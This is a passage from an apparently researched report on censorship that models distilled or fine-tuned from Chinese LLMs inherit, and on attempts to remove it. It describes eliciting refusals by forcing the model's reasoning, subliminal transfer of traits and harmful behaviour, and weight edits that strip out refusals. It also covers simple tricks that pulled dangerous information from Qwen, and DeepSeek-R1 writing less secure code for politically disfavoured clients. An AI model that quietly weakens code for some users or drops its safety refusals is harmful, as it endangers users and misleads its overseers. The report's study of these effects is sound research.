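Part of the gap comes from the prompts. Most of Cyberey and Evans's prompts seem to come from the collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected for containing too many harmful requests. The rest came from a set built from questions that an earlier Qwen model refused, which makes refusals by Qwen-based students more likely. But ordinary caution cannot explain the whole result, because the 32B model refused 44 percent of the political prompts and only 26 percent of 513 plainly harmful ones.

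The format of the prompts may matter more. These models write their reasoning after a special marker. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt with that marker, so the model could either reason first or answer directly. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker, which makes the model reason. Naseh and colleagues do not state which format they used, but their results look like those of models that had to reason, since most of the censored answers came after some reasoning, while at least 95 percent of the refusals in Cyberey and Evans's test came without any.

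By a rough estimate from their figures, when the three models did reason, they refused 0.3, 4 and 8 percent of the time, in order of size. These rates are much closer to those Naseh and colleagues found, although the models may have reasoned mainly about the milder questions. Similarly, when Naseh and colleagues forced R1 itself to begin reasoning, it answered nearly all the prompts it had previously censored.

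Besides the refusals, Cyberey and Evans found that the models skipped their reasoning but used no refusal phrase on another 33 to 44 percent of the political prompts. Many of these answers followed the Chinese government's position, especially on questions about China's sovereignty. On harmless prompts, the models skipped their reasoning no more than 3 percent of the time.

All three of these students were built on Qwen, so some of their restrictions could have come from Alibaba. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied the 70B student, which DeepSeek built on Llama 3.3. They started the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it complete the list. To check each topic, they had the model write six requests about it and try to answer them, and they counted the topic as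 forbidden if the model refused at least half the time.

The separate check avoids the main weakness of the "think token forcing" that Colville and colleagues used with Qwen3. To test the method, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu 3, an American model with public training data, and found more than four-fifths of the topics the model had learned to refuse.

The 70B student refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and COVID-19. The original Llama 3.3 answered requests on all these subjects, so the student must have acquired the restrictions during DeepSeek's training. The student skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of its refusals, but skipping alone seldom caused a refusal. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three.

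This is the same 70B model that censored only 0.15 percent of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* may therefore be right about the models, even though the study it cites measured almost no transfer. A product built on one of these students may seem free of R1's restrictions when its host forces the model to reason, but show them when the host does not. Lightblue's Japanese model, for example, started from the 7B student, which skipped its reasoning on three-quarters of Cyberey and Evans's political prompts.

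### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up its teacher's habits from unrelated material, so filtering political questions and their answers out of the training data may not be enough to keep the teacher's politics out of the student. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to like owls more, although its training data never mentioned them.

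According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a software vendor's guide, the researchers got similar results with computer code and mathematical reasoning, and they also transferred some harmful behaviour. Neither human readers nor AI classifiers could reliably find the trait in the training data. But the researchers found the effect reliably only when the teacher and the student started from the same model or very similar ones.

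A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and the student both begin with the weights θ₀, and that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input x. Let J describe how the output on x changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, and one small training step of size η moves the student's weights by

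step = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply the step by the direction in which the teacher moved:

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the step either moves the student in the teacher's direction or does not move it along that direction. This holds for any x, including a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait. It also covers only one small step, so it does not show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

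In practice the effect can be fragile. Penligent describes a 2026 study in which it was strongest with adapters of moderate size and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the student model having the same system prompt, or similar surrounding text, in training and testing. These conditions are not rare among commercial derivatives, since most derivatives of Qwen are adapters.

This mechanism is unlikely to explain the censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models, because they did not share a starting model with their teacher, R1. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3, while the distilled models were built on Qwen and Llama. Censored answers among the 800,000 training samples are a more likely cause.

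### CTGT's finance model

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported an experiment testing whether finance problems could pass on DeepSeek's censorship when DeepSeek V4 Flash was distilled into GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, described the results in a forum post titled *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

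To separate censorship of Chinese subjects from general caution, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere. A question about the Great Leap Forward, for instance, had a counterpart about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. Four AI models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how fully and accurately they dealt with the facts. Their scores agreed closely with 96 scores from people (a correlation of 0.948). CTGT then calculated

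gap = average score on the non-Chinese questions − average score on the Chinese questions

A model that treats both kinds of question alike has a gap near zero. On the main political questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a gap of 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. Gorlla reports that every student stayed within one point of its original. Penligent's figures differ slightly, with GPT-OSS going from a gap of 0.43 before training to −1.39 after training with DeepSeek's help, a change of nearly two points. By either account, the student did not move towards DeepSeek.

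Much of this follows from how CTGT trained the student, GPT-OSS. None of the training material touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, so the student had no censored answers to copy. DeepSeek also wrote very little of the text. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek supplied a short hint. GPT-OSS then wrote the continuation itself, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on the teacher's whole answers and is exposed to far more of its style.

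Readers of Gorlla's post objected that the result was obvious, since nobody would expect finance problems to teach a model about Tiananmen. Gorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result too, but that claims about distillation should rest on data. The readers also overlooked subliminal learning, which is the reason to test unrelated examples. But DeepSeek V4 and GPT-OSS do not share a starting model, so Cloud and colleagues' work also predicts no transfer. CTGT's result is consistent with that prediction, but a harder test would use a teacher and a student descended from the same checkpoint.

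Albergotti (2026) reported the experiment for the news site Semafor in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the student cited evidence that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The headline is misleading because the student was an American model, with no Chinese censorship to undo. One American model did not acquire a restriction in this experiment, which is no reason to expect that a company can remove one by fine-tuning Qwen or DeepSeek itself.

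Albergotti also notes that CTGT tested only one pairing of teacher and student, did not test prompts that trigger general safety rules, and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses. Gorlla says such firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT says the models it sells do not use Chinese models, but evidence that distillation is safe could still help its business. It has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

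It is also unclear how much DeepSeek, the Chinese teacher model, added in CTGT's experiment. In a second version, GPT-OSS wrote its own hints and, according to Penligent, did almost as well on finance problems as the version that used DeepSeek's. CTGT chose to offer the version that used GPT-OSS's own hints.

The company plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. Gorlla expects transfer to be most likely when both models are Chinese. If subliminal learning is the cause, though, transfer depends on the models' weights rather than their nationality. DeepSeek and Qwen were pretrained separately, so finance answers from DeepSeek should carry no more hidden censorship into Qwen than into GPT-OSS. It would be riskier for a developer to train a pretrained Qwen checkpoint on mathematics answers from Alibaba's post-trained version of the same model. This could bring back some of the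 restrictions that the developer might have chosen the checkpoint to avoid.

Researchers have begun to test related cases involving safety behaviour, which raise the same problem. In one example from *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), two student models received the same harmful request. The control student turned the request into a warning, while a student trained only on harmless data from the teacher under study complied. A single pair of answers cannot show how common this is.

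*Imprinting* (2026) describes an experimental design that would work well for studying political censorship. It uses three versions of a teacher model: the original, one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids them. All three answer the same science and mathematics questions, and the training data include only questions that all three can answer correctly. Each student model learns from one teacher's answers, which contain no harmful requests or refusals. Any difference between the students must therefore come from how the teachers wrote their correct answers. Replacing the harm-avoiding teacher with one that censors Chinese politics would directly test whether a student can pick up censorship from harmless training data.

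### State media in training text

A model can also learn a government's views directly from text, even when no Chinese model is involved. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text that remains after state censorship. The text may contain no refusals and few slogans, but if it seldom expresses views the state prohibits, the model may be less likely to express them.

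The study in *Nature* that compared Chinese and English answers from Claude and GPT models also looked for this kind of influence in training data. Osmonbekov reports that the researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of text for training language models. They then checked whether American models had learned from Chinese state media. Three GPT models and two Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from coordinated state reports at rates between 3 and nearly 10 percent. This suggests that the models were trained on the reports, although the phrases could have come from other publications that quoted them.

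The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on news scripted by the Chinese state. They chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80 percent of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original Llama said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 articles called China democratic and used the Communist Party's phrase "people's democracy".

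This is the clearest evidence that state-controlled text can change a Western model's political answers, because the researchers caused the change themselves. It does not show how large the effect is in ordinary training, where state media are mixed with vast amounts of other text. Llama 2's earlier training data also contained so little state media that the model may have been unusually easy to influence.

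This is much more text than the 30 examples that taught Qwen to censor questions about Taiwan. The two experiments measured different things, but the gap is plausible. A model can copy a single canned reply almost word for word, while a general sympathy for a government affects many different answers. Thousands of ordinary-looking news articles would also be much harder to find in a training set than 30 canned replies, which someone could search for and delete.

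The researchers could not retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's private models, so for those they relied on comparing Chinese and English answers. In that comparison, GPT-3.5 (72.6 percent) leaned the same way as the newer models. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the Llama experiment, because Chinese text differs from English text in many ways, and people writing in Chinese may describe their country more favourably without any instruction from the state.

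A similar pattern appears in other countries with little press freedom, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to Chinese explains the result. The researchers found this pattern by putting 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. But these countries differ from those with more press freedom in many ways, such as how much independent writing exists in their languages, so the audit cannot prove that state media caused the difference.

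These findings do not show that Beijing set out to influence American models. Developers collect web text in bulk, and state media publish a great deal that anyone can copy. The researchers worry that people reading a chatbot's answer can no longer see where a claim came from, an effect they describe as "laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text".

A builder therefore cannot rule out inherited state framing by choosing an American upstream model, particularly for a Chinese-language product. The builder's own training could add to the problem. Continued pretraining often uses local news and web pages, and where the government controls the press, that text may introduce the government's version of events into the model.

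## Attempts to remove inherited censorship

Undoing a model's political restrictions requires getting it to answer questions it used to refuse, give accurate facts, and stop presenting the Chinese government's account as its own. A retrained model can answer every question and still get the facts wrong, or give the right facts and then defend the government's conduct.

Refusals seem to be the easiest part of inherited censorship to remove. Two of the Japanese derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi tested refused none of 300 sensitive questions, although they mention no deliberate attempt to remove censorship from these models. The programmer Willison (2024) described tests in which some Dolphin 2 models, fine-tuned from Qwen 2, seemed to have lost most or all of Qwen 2's Chinese restrictions. People can also get past many refusals with specially worded prompts or by editing the weights to suppress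 them.

### Perplexity's R1-1776

In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. The classifier identified 40,000 prompts with high confidence, and Perplexity discarded any that contained personal information.

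For each remaining prompt, Perplexity produced a factual answer with reasoning in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on these examples. Including the reasoning probably helped, since R1 normally skips it when it censors. Perplexity found it hard to get accurate, well-reasoned answers, and it did not disclose its sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Outsiders therefore cannot check the facts it taught the model.

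Perplexity tested R1-1776, its modified version of R1, on about 1,000 prompts in several languages, using people and AI judges to check the answers for evasion or censorship. By its count, the original R1 censored its answers to about 85 percent of the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 about 73 percent and R1-1776 none. OpenAI's o3-mini censored about 1 percent, so the set probably contained few of the harmful requests that had led o3-mini-high to refuse 83 percent of an earlier collection. Perplexity released the weights for free but also offered the model through its API, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

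Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1-1776 on the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored and found no canned replies or refusals. They used Perplexity's API, which could have added its own instructions, but the result is still strong evidence that fine-tuning can eliminate open refusals from a very large model.

The researchers also compared the accuracy of R1-1776's answers with that of the original R1's, which answers nearly all of these prompts when forced to reason first. For 600 prompts, they had two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, pick the answer each judged more accurate. o3 picked the original R1's answer 62.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 picked it 58.2 percent. GPT-4.1 also found R1's answers closer to those of a third OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, in about 70 percent of cases.

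With 600 prompts, these margins are too large to be due to chance. But the judges had to pick a winner each time, so the result does not show how many errors either model made. The judges were also language models, which could be wrong about obscure Chinese dissidents. The comparison with o3-mini-high is weaker still because it treats one American model's answers as a neutral standard.

### Why an uncensored answer can be wrong

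One of the prompts concerned the dissident Qin Yongmin. R1-1776's answer described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, and criticised the Communist Party's intolerance of dissent. GPT-4.1 rated both claims about Qin as false, on the grounds that his activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and that he signed Charter 08 but did not write it. The original R1's answer was correct on these points.

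Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse does not fill the gaps in its knowledge that the refusals hid. A model that never learned the details of a well-known Chinese dissident's life may invent a connection with Tiananmen or Charter 08, because such a person is quite likely to have one.

The original R1 had the facts about Qin, so ignorance doesn't explain the error. Perplexity's training may have taught the model to write a confident, critical account of any dissident that includes the best-known events. Or the error may have been chance, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In either case, a test that checks only for refusals and official slogans would count the answer as a success.

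### Edited versions of Qwen

Interpretic AI released an edited version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. Interpretic's AI judge marked 87 percent of the original model's answers to sensitive questions as censored, compared with 3.5 percent (4 of 113) of the edited model's. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Interpretic calls its method a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. It also has not said whether anyone checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

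Interpretic tested the political questions only in Chinese and warns that a substantive answer may be incorrect. Applying Pan and Xu's accuracy scoring to both versions of Qwen would show whether the edit restored facts or only led the model to give substantive answers.

Hirundo, which sells fixes for open-weight models, used further training to remove political behaviour from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct while keeping its other abilities. On a 500-question test that Hirundo wrote itself, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent.

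The retraining also affected the security of the model's code. The gaps Hirundo had reported between clients were no longer statistically significant. But there was still a significant gap between the American defence contractor and a neutral client in another comparison. Hirundo thinks the model now responds to the type of organisation instead of its country. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's results.

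### Facts and framing in Arete-27B

Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values", using a model called Inkling as the teacher, and published the result, Arete-27B, in November 2026. *Introducing Arete-27B* reports tests of Arete and other models on 803 prompts about subjects such as freedom of expression, surveillance, democracy and the environment, and measures factual accuracy and political framing separately.

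For each prompt, Nous Research took two to four required facts from a dated source article. Another AI model, Grok 4.7, judged whether each answer stated, missed or contradicted these facts, without being told which model had written it. An answer scored 5 if it stated all of them, and 0 if it stated none or contradicted any.

Grok separately checked answers for propaganda. An answer counted as propaganda if it replaced a fact with the Chinese state's official line, or if it stated the facts but endorsed the state's conduct. Merely reporting the Party's position did not count. Grok had to quote the offending phrase.

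| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Answers with propaganda (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 3.96 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15 |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22 |

Retraining removed nearly all of the propaganda but closed only about 40 percent of the gap between Qwen and Inkling in how many facts they stated. A model that states more facts does not always repeat less propaganda. GLM, a Chinese model, stated slightly more facts than Arete but adopted the official line far more often. Google's Gemma almost never adopted the official line but stated fewer facts than Arete, so a low fact score is not in itself a sign of censorship.

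The scoring rule may account for much of Arete's gain in facts. Suppose that every Qwen answer with propaganda scored 0 for facts. Those answers were 22 percent of the total, so the other 78 percent must have averaged

2.32 ÷ 0.78 = 2.97

Arete's average over all the prompts was 2.98, almost the same. On this assumption, the retraining stopped Qwen from contradicting facts but did not make it state more of them in its other answers. The assumption is probably too strong, because some answers with propaganda also stated the facts, so Arete may have improved a little in the other answers too.

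Nous Research has an interest in showing that its training worked, but it has published the model, the training data and the full test, so others can check its figures. It also removed training prompts that overlapped with the test. To check the judge, people graded only 25 answers by hand, and the company used those graded answers to revise the scoring instructions.

The test cannot show whether Arete is politically neutral. It measures the Chinese government's framing but not an American or free-market slant, which training for "Western values" could introduce. Nous Research is open about aiming for those values and argues that developers should make models that reflect their own worldviews.

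### What censored models know

Retraining can recover a fact only if the model already learned it or the new examples supply it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* offers evidence that Chinese models have learned much of what they withhold. The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B often answered with false statements, on subjects such as Falun Gong, Tibet and the Uyghurs. The model sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so it must have learned at least some of the facts.

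The researchers then tried to make the model answer truthfully more often. One of the most effective methods was honesty fine-tuning, which trains the model on general examples of honest behaviour, such as an honest answer given after an instruction to deceive. Two methods that changed only the text given to the model also worked well, and they greatly improved the answers of three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, which had all started with honesty scores below 30 percent.

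General honesty training could take less work than Perplexity's approach, because nobody has to write answers about 300 censored topics. It also gives the developer less opportunity to add its own factual errors or political opinions. But the researchers selected questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly, so their results provide little evidence about facts that were missing from its training text. The list of correct facts came from another language model, so it may contain errors.

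Censored models were also good at recognising their own false answers. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its answers as truthful or deceptive, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. A developer could use this check to flag doubtful answers for a person to review.

### Whether official guidance survives

After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released versions with the refusals removed, and some technology executives argued that the model was essentially safe apart from "half-baked censorship". The China Media Project objects that a model without refusals can still steer its users. Colville and colleagues report that the modified DeepSeek versions still gave guided answers.

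The China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) points to Chinese tests for AI models as a likely cause. The tests include questions whose expected answers follow the Communist Party's political red lines, so a developer that wants to do well on them has a reason to teach its model the official answers as well as when to refuse. The article also criticised Nvidia for possibly giving "a green light for official propaganda" despite having strong reasons to filter that propaganda out of DeepSeek.

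The China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) similarly argues that Alibaba trained Qwen3 to be positive about almost anything to do with China. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) quotes rules that Qwen produced when researchers probed it, including "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world." When asked about other countries' reputations, Qwen instead gave a rule to be neutral and objective. A model can invent such rules, but that is less likely here because the rules differed between countries. If Qwen does follow rules like these, it would still follow them after its refusals were removed.

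Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 for refusals and canned replies but not for subtle guidance, so their results do not show whether subtle guidance remains. Interpretic's results are similarly limited, because an answer can be substantive and still slanted. Hirundo and Nous Research counted propaganda directly, and both report that training removed most of it. The objection is therefore convincing against methods that remove only refusals, but too pessimistic if it means that developers cannot change a model's framing.

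Colville and colleagues write that developers "struggled to remove" the guidance in Chinese models, but they don't report that ABEJA, the Japanese company whose model defended China's record in Xinjiang, tried to do so. The ABEJA case is evidence that the guidance can survive ordinary adaptation, but not that it can survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

Some guidance would escape all of these tests. Kimi, for example, could have listed the South Xinjiang study tour first without making a false statement or using an official slogan. Grok would then have had no phrase to quote, and the tour's position in the list would not have affected a fact score. A tester could look for this kind of guidance by asking Qwen3.8 and Arete for recommendations and having China specialists compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

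### Side effects

Removing censorship seems to do little harm to a model's general ability. R1-1776 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of the original R1 on three tests of language and mathematics. On a fourth, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 79.8 percent, compared with 80.96 percent for R1. Hirundo's retrained model performed about as well on ten other programming tasks as it had before retraining. These tests would not detect the kind of error R1-1776 made about Qin Yongmin, so a developer also needs to check the accuracy of the political answers.

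Safety refusals are at greater risk. The model page for *yaya libre3.8*, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed, warns that it will comply with harmful and illegal requests that the original would refuse. Albergotti, writing about CTGT's distilled model, argues that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails are too.

Training a model on political answers could remove censorship more selectively than an edit that suppresses all refusals, because the training examples need not include help with anything dangerous. But political and safety refusals may not be fully separate inside a model. For instance, R1's standard refusal to answer questions about Tiananmen reads much like an ordinary safety refusal. The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's R1 1776 reports tests of political answers, mathematics and reasoning, but none of harmful requests, so it does not show whether the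 model kept its safety refusals.

A developer who checks whether further training has weakened a model's safeguards also needs to test the original model, since its safeguards may already be weak. Colville and colleagues found that simple tricks could get dangerous information from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English, although the same tricks failed in Chinese. ABEJA's derivative had a similar weakness. If the researchers had tested only the derivative, they might have blamed ABEJA's training for a problem already present in the original.

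A model that seems repaired in one language may also remain restricted in another, just as GLM-5 looked open in English and restricted in Mandarin. Interpretic ran its political test in Chinese, while Nous Research drew its prompts from English-language sources, so neither company's result can be assumed to hold in the other language. A Malaysian company building on an edited Qwen model would need to repeat the political and safety tests in Malay.

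## Commercial products built on Chinese models

Commercial products are harder to test than models such as Qwen and Kimi, which anyone can download, because outsiders can reach a product only through its own interface and its maker may not disclose which model it uses. The best-documented American cases are the coding tool Cursor, Airbnb's customer service agent and the delivery company DoorDash, all subjects of a congressional inquiry. Few people would use any of them to discuss politics, so inherited restrictions may matter little unless they also affect ordinary work such as writing code.

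### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company that made Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. Anysphere advertised it as "frontier-level" at coding and published prices and test scores, but did not name the model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests. One request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The name points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. Fynn's discovery depended on an oversight and on a label that Cursor could have changed.

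Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement on 20 March (reproduced in Willison, 2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's customers, however, did not know what they were using.

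Robinson also said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. This share is a poor measure of how much of Kimi's behaviour remains, because compute is the number of calculations in training, whatever their purpose. Naseh and colleagues made a Qwen model censor nearly all questions about Taiwan by adding only 30 training examples, which took very little compute. A company can also use a great deal of compute to train a model on programming without changing its answers about Xinjiang.

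Cursor trained Composer 2 almost entirely on programming. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model for its coding knowledge, its ability to predict Cursor's own code and its running costs, among other things. The team continued the pretraining on a mix of mostly code, briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. It rewarded correct and concise code, with extra rewards for coding style and communication.

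Composer 2.5, which followed in May, is a good illustration of the problem with compute shares. It starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, but Cursor's own training makes up 85 percent of the compute, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*. If B is the compute in the Kimi base, the totals are

Composer 2: B ÷ 0.25 = 4B

Composer 2.5: B ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7B

Kimi's share fell from 25 to 15 percent only because Cursor's part grew from 3B to about 5.7B. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the newer model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic coding tasks. The drop in Kimi's share therefore doesn't show whether the model's political answers changed.

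Cursor's method may even have helped to preserve inherited behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the team used a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the usual form of this technique, training maximises

reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where the reference is an earlier version of the model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model then loses points for changing its word choices more than the reward justifies. But the penalty applies to programming tasks, so it gives political answers no direct protection.

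The CEIAS test showed that Kimi K2.5 had restrictions that Composer could have inherited, but the training recipe is not enough to tell whether Composer kept them.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, on 14 August 2026 in a deal that valued Cursor at $60 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Users can still choose models from other companies. Cursor was already training new models from scratch before the takeover, so it may stop using Kimi, but customers cannot tell from the new name whether it has. Anyone who runs Composer 2.5 under the Grok brand is still using a derivative of a Chinese model.

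### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb opened its English-language AI customer service agent to all its American users in May 2025. The agent can help with tasks such as changing or cancelling a reservation. Fortune (2025) reported that it used 13 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and had reduced the number of users who needed a human representative by 15 percent. Chief executive Brian Chesky said Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The company used OpenAI's latest models much less in the live service.

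Airbnb later placed less emphasis on Qwen. In May 2026 Chesky said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and gave no data to Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In November the company said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese models, all open-source and hosted only by approved American providers. The Reuters story that carried this statement, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, also says that Qwen powers the customer service agent.

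These accounts may both be true. Chesky was talking about one agent in 2025, while the statement a year later covers all of Airbnb's AI. Airbnb may also have moved work away from Qwen since then. Outsiders cannot tell without figures for how many requests each model handles.

Airbnb's assurances cover data and hosting, but American hosting does not remove the political restrictions in Qwen's weights. Most questions about refunds will not trigger those restrictions. Questions about Taiwan are more likely to cause problems, because Airbnb's business involves place names and Qwen 3.5 inserted Chinese positions into nearly all its answers about Taiwan in the CEIAS test. Airbnb has not said which version of Qwen it uses, and its instructions to the agent may prevent such remarks.

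DoorDash reportedly uses Kimi for programming. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), Hirundo's account of its Qwen test, cites Fortune for this claim. Two House committees asked DoorDash about Chinese models in July 2026, but their announcement, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), included no comment from the company. It is therefore unclear which version of Kimi DoorDash uses, who hosts it and what the code does.

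Luria also lists two products for lawyers, a Kimi-based model from the legal AI company Harvey and an in-house Thomson Reuters model descended from Qwen. Political restrictions could matter more in these products than in a delivery app, because lawyers work on asylum claims, sanctions and human rights.

### Code for politically sensitive clients

If DoorDash's programmers never ask Kimi about politics, they could inherit a political problem only through the code it writes. CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1 for such an effect. It ran the released weights directly, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the results.

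CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested R1 on 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions named different clients and places, all irrelevant to the task. R1 received each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). In a check against a person's scores for 85 of the answers, the judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

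R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no client or place, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

The Tibet figure is also less certain than the total of 30,250 prompts suggests. One version of the system prompt yields only 250 answers (50 × 5). If the baseline also rests on 250, the standard error of the difference is

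√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in roughly 3 percent of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all had statistically significant effects. That is stronger evidence if it pooled several prompts for each group, but it does not give the figures.

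DeepSeek's R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, but it usually skipped the reasoning when asked direct political questions.

CrowdStrike reports similar and often stronger effects in the 70B model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Llama, but it publishes no rates for that model. If the finding is right, the weakness passed to a derivative of an American model.

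Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder measured flaws more directly, by attacking running applications instead of asking an AI judge. Luria reports that the model built 190 applications each for an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and another 380 for neutral clients, either unnamed or a football fan club. In a smaller run of 70 applications per prompt, Hirundo also told the model to write secure code, but the American contractor's applications were still less secure than the neutral ones.

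Share of code with the flaw in question, in percent:

| Test | Sensitive client | Comparison | Absolute gap (points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, R1: Tibet against no client | 27.2 | 19 | 8.2 | 43 |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder: American against Chinese contractor | 70 | 59 | 11 | 19 |
| Hirundo: American contractor against neutral, with security instruction | 74 | 59 | 15 | 27 |
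| Hirundo: Hong Kong group against neutral, data leaks only | nearly 50 | about 33 | over 10 | 28 |

(The relative increases for Hirundo are the company's own figures and may differ slightly from those calculated with these rounded rates.) CrowdStrike's effect is twice as large as Hirundo's first one in relative terms, but smaller in absolute terms. The baselines are also hard to compare because CrowdStrike's judge and Hirundo's attacks measure different things.

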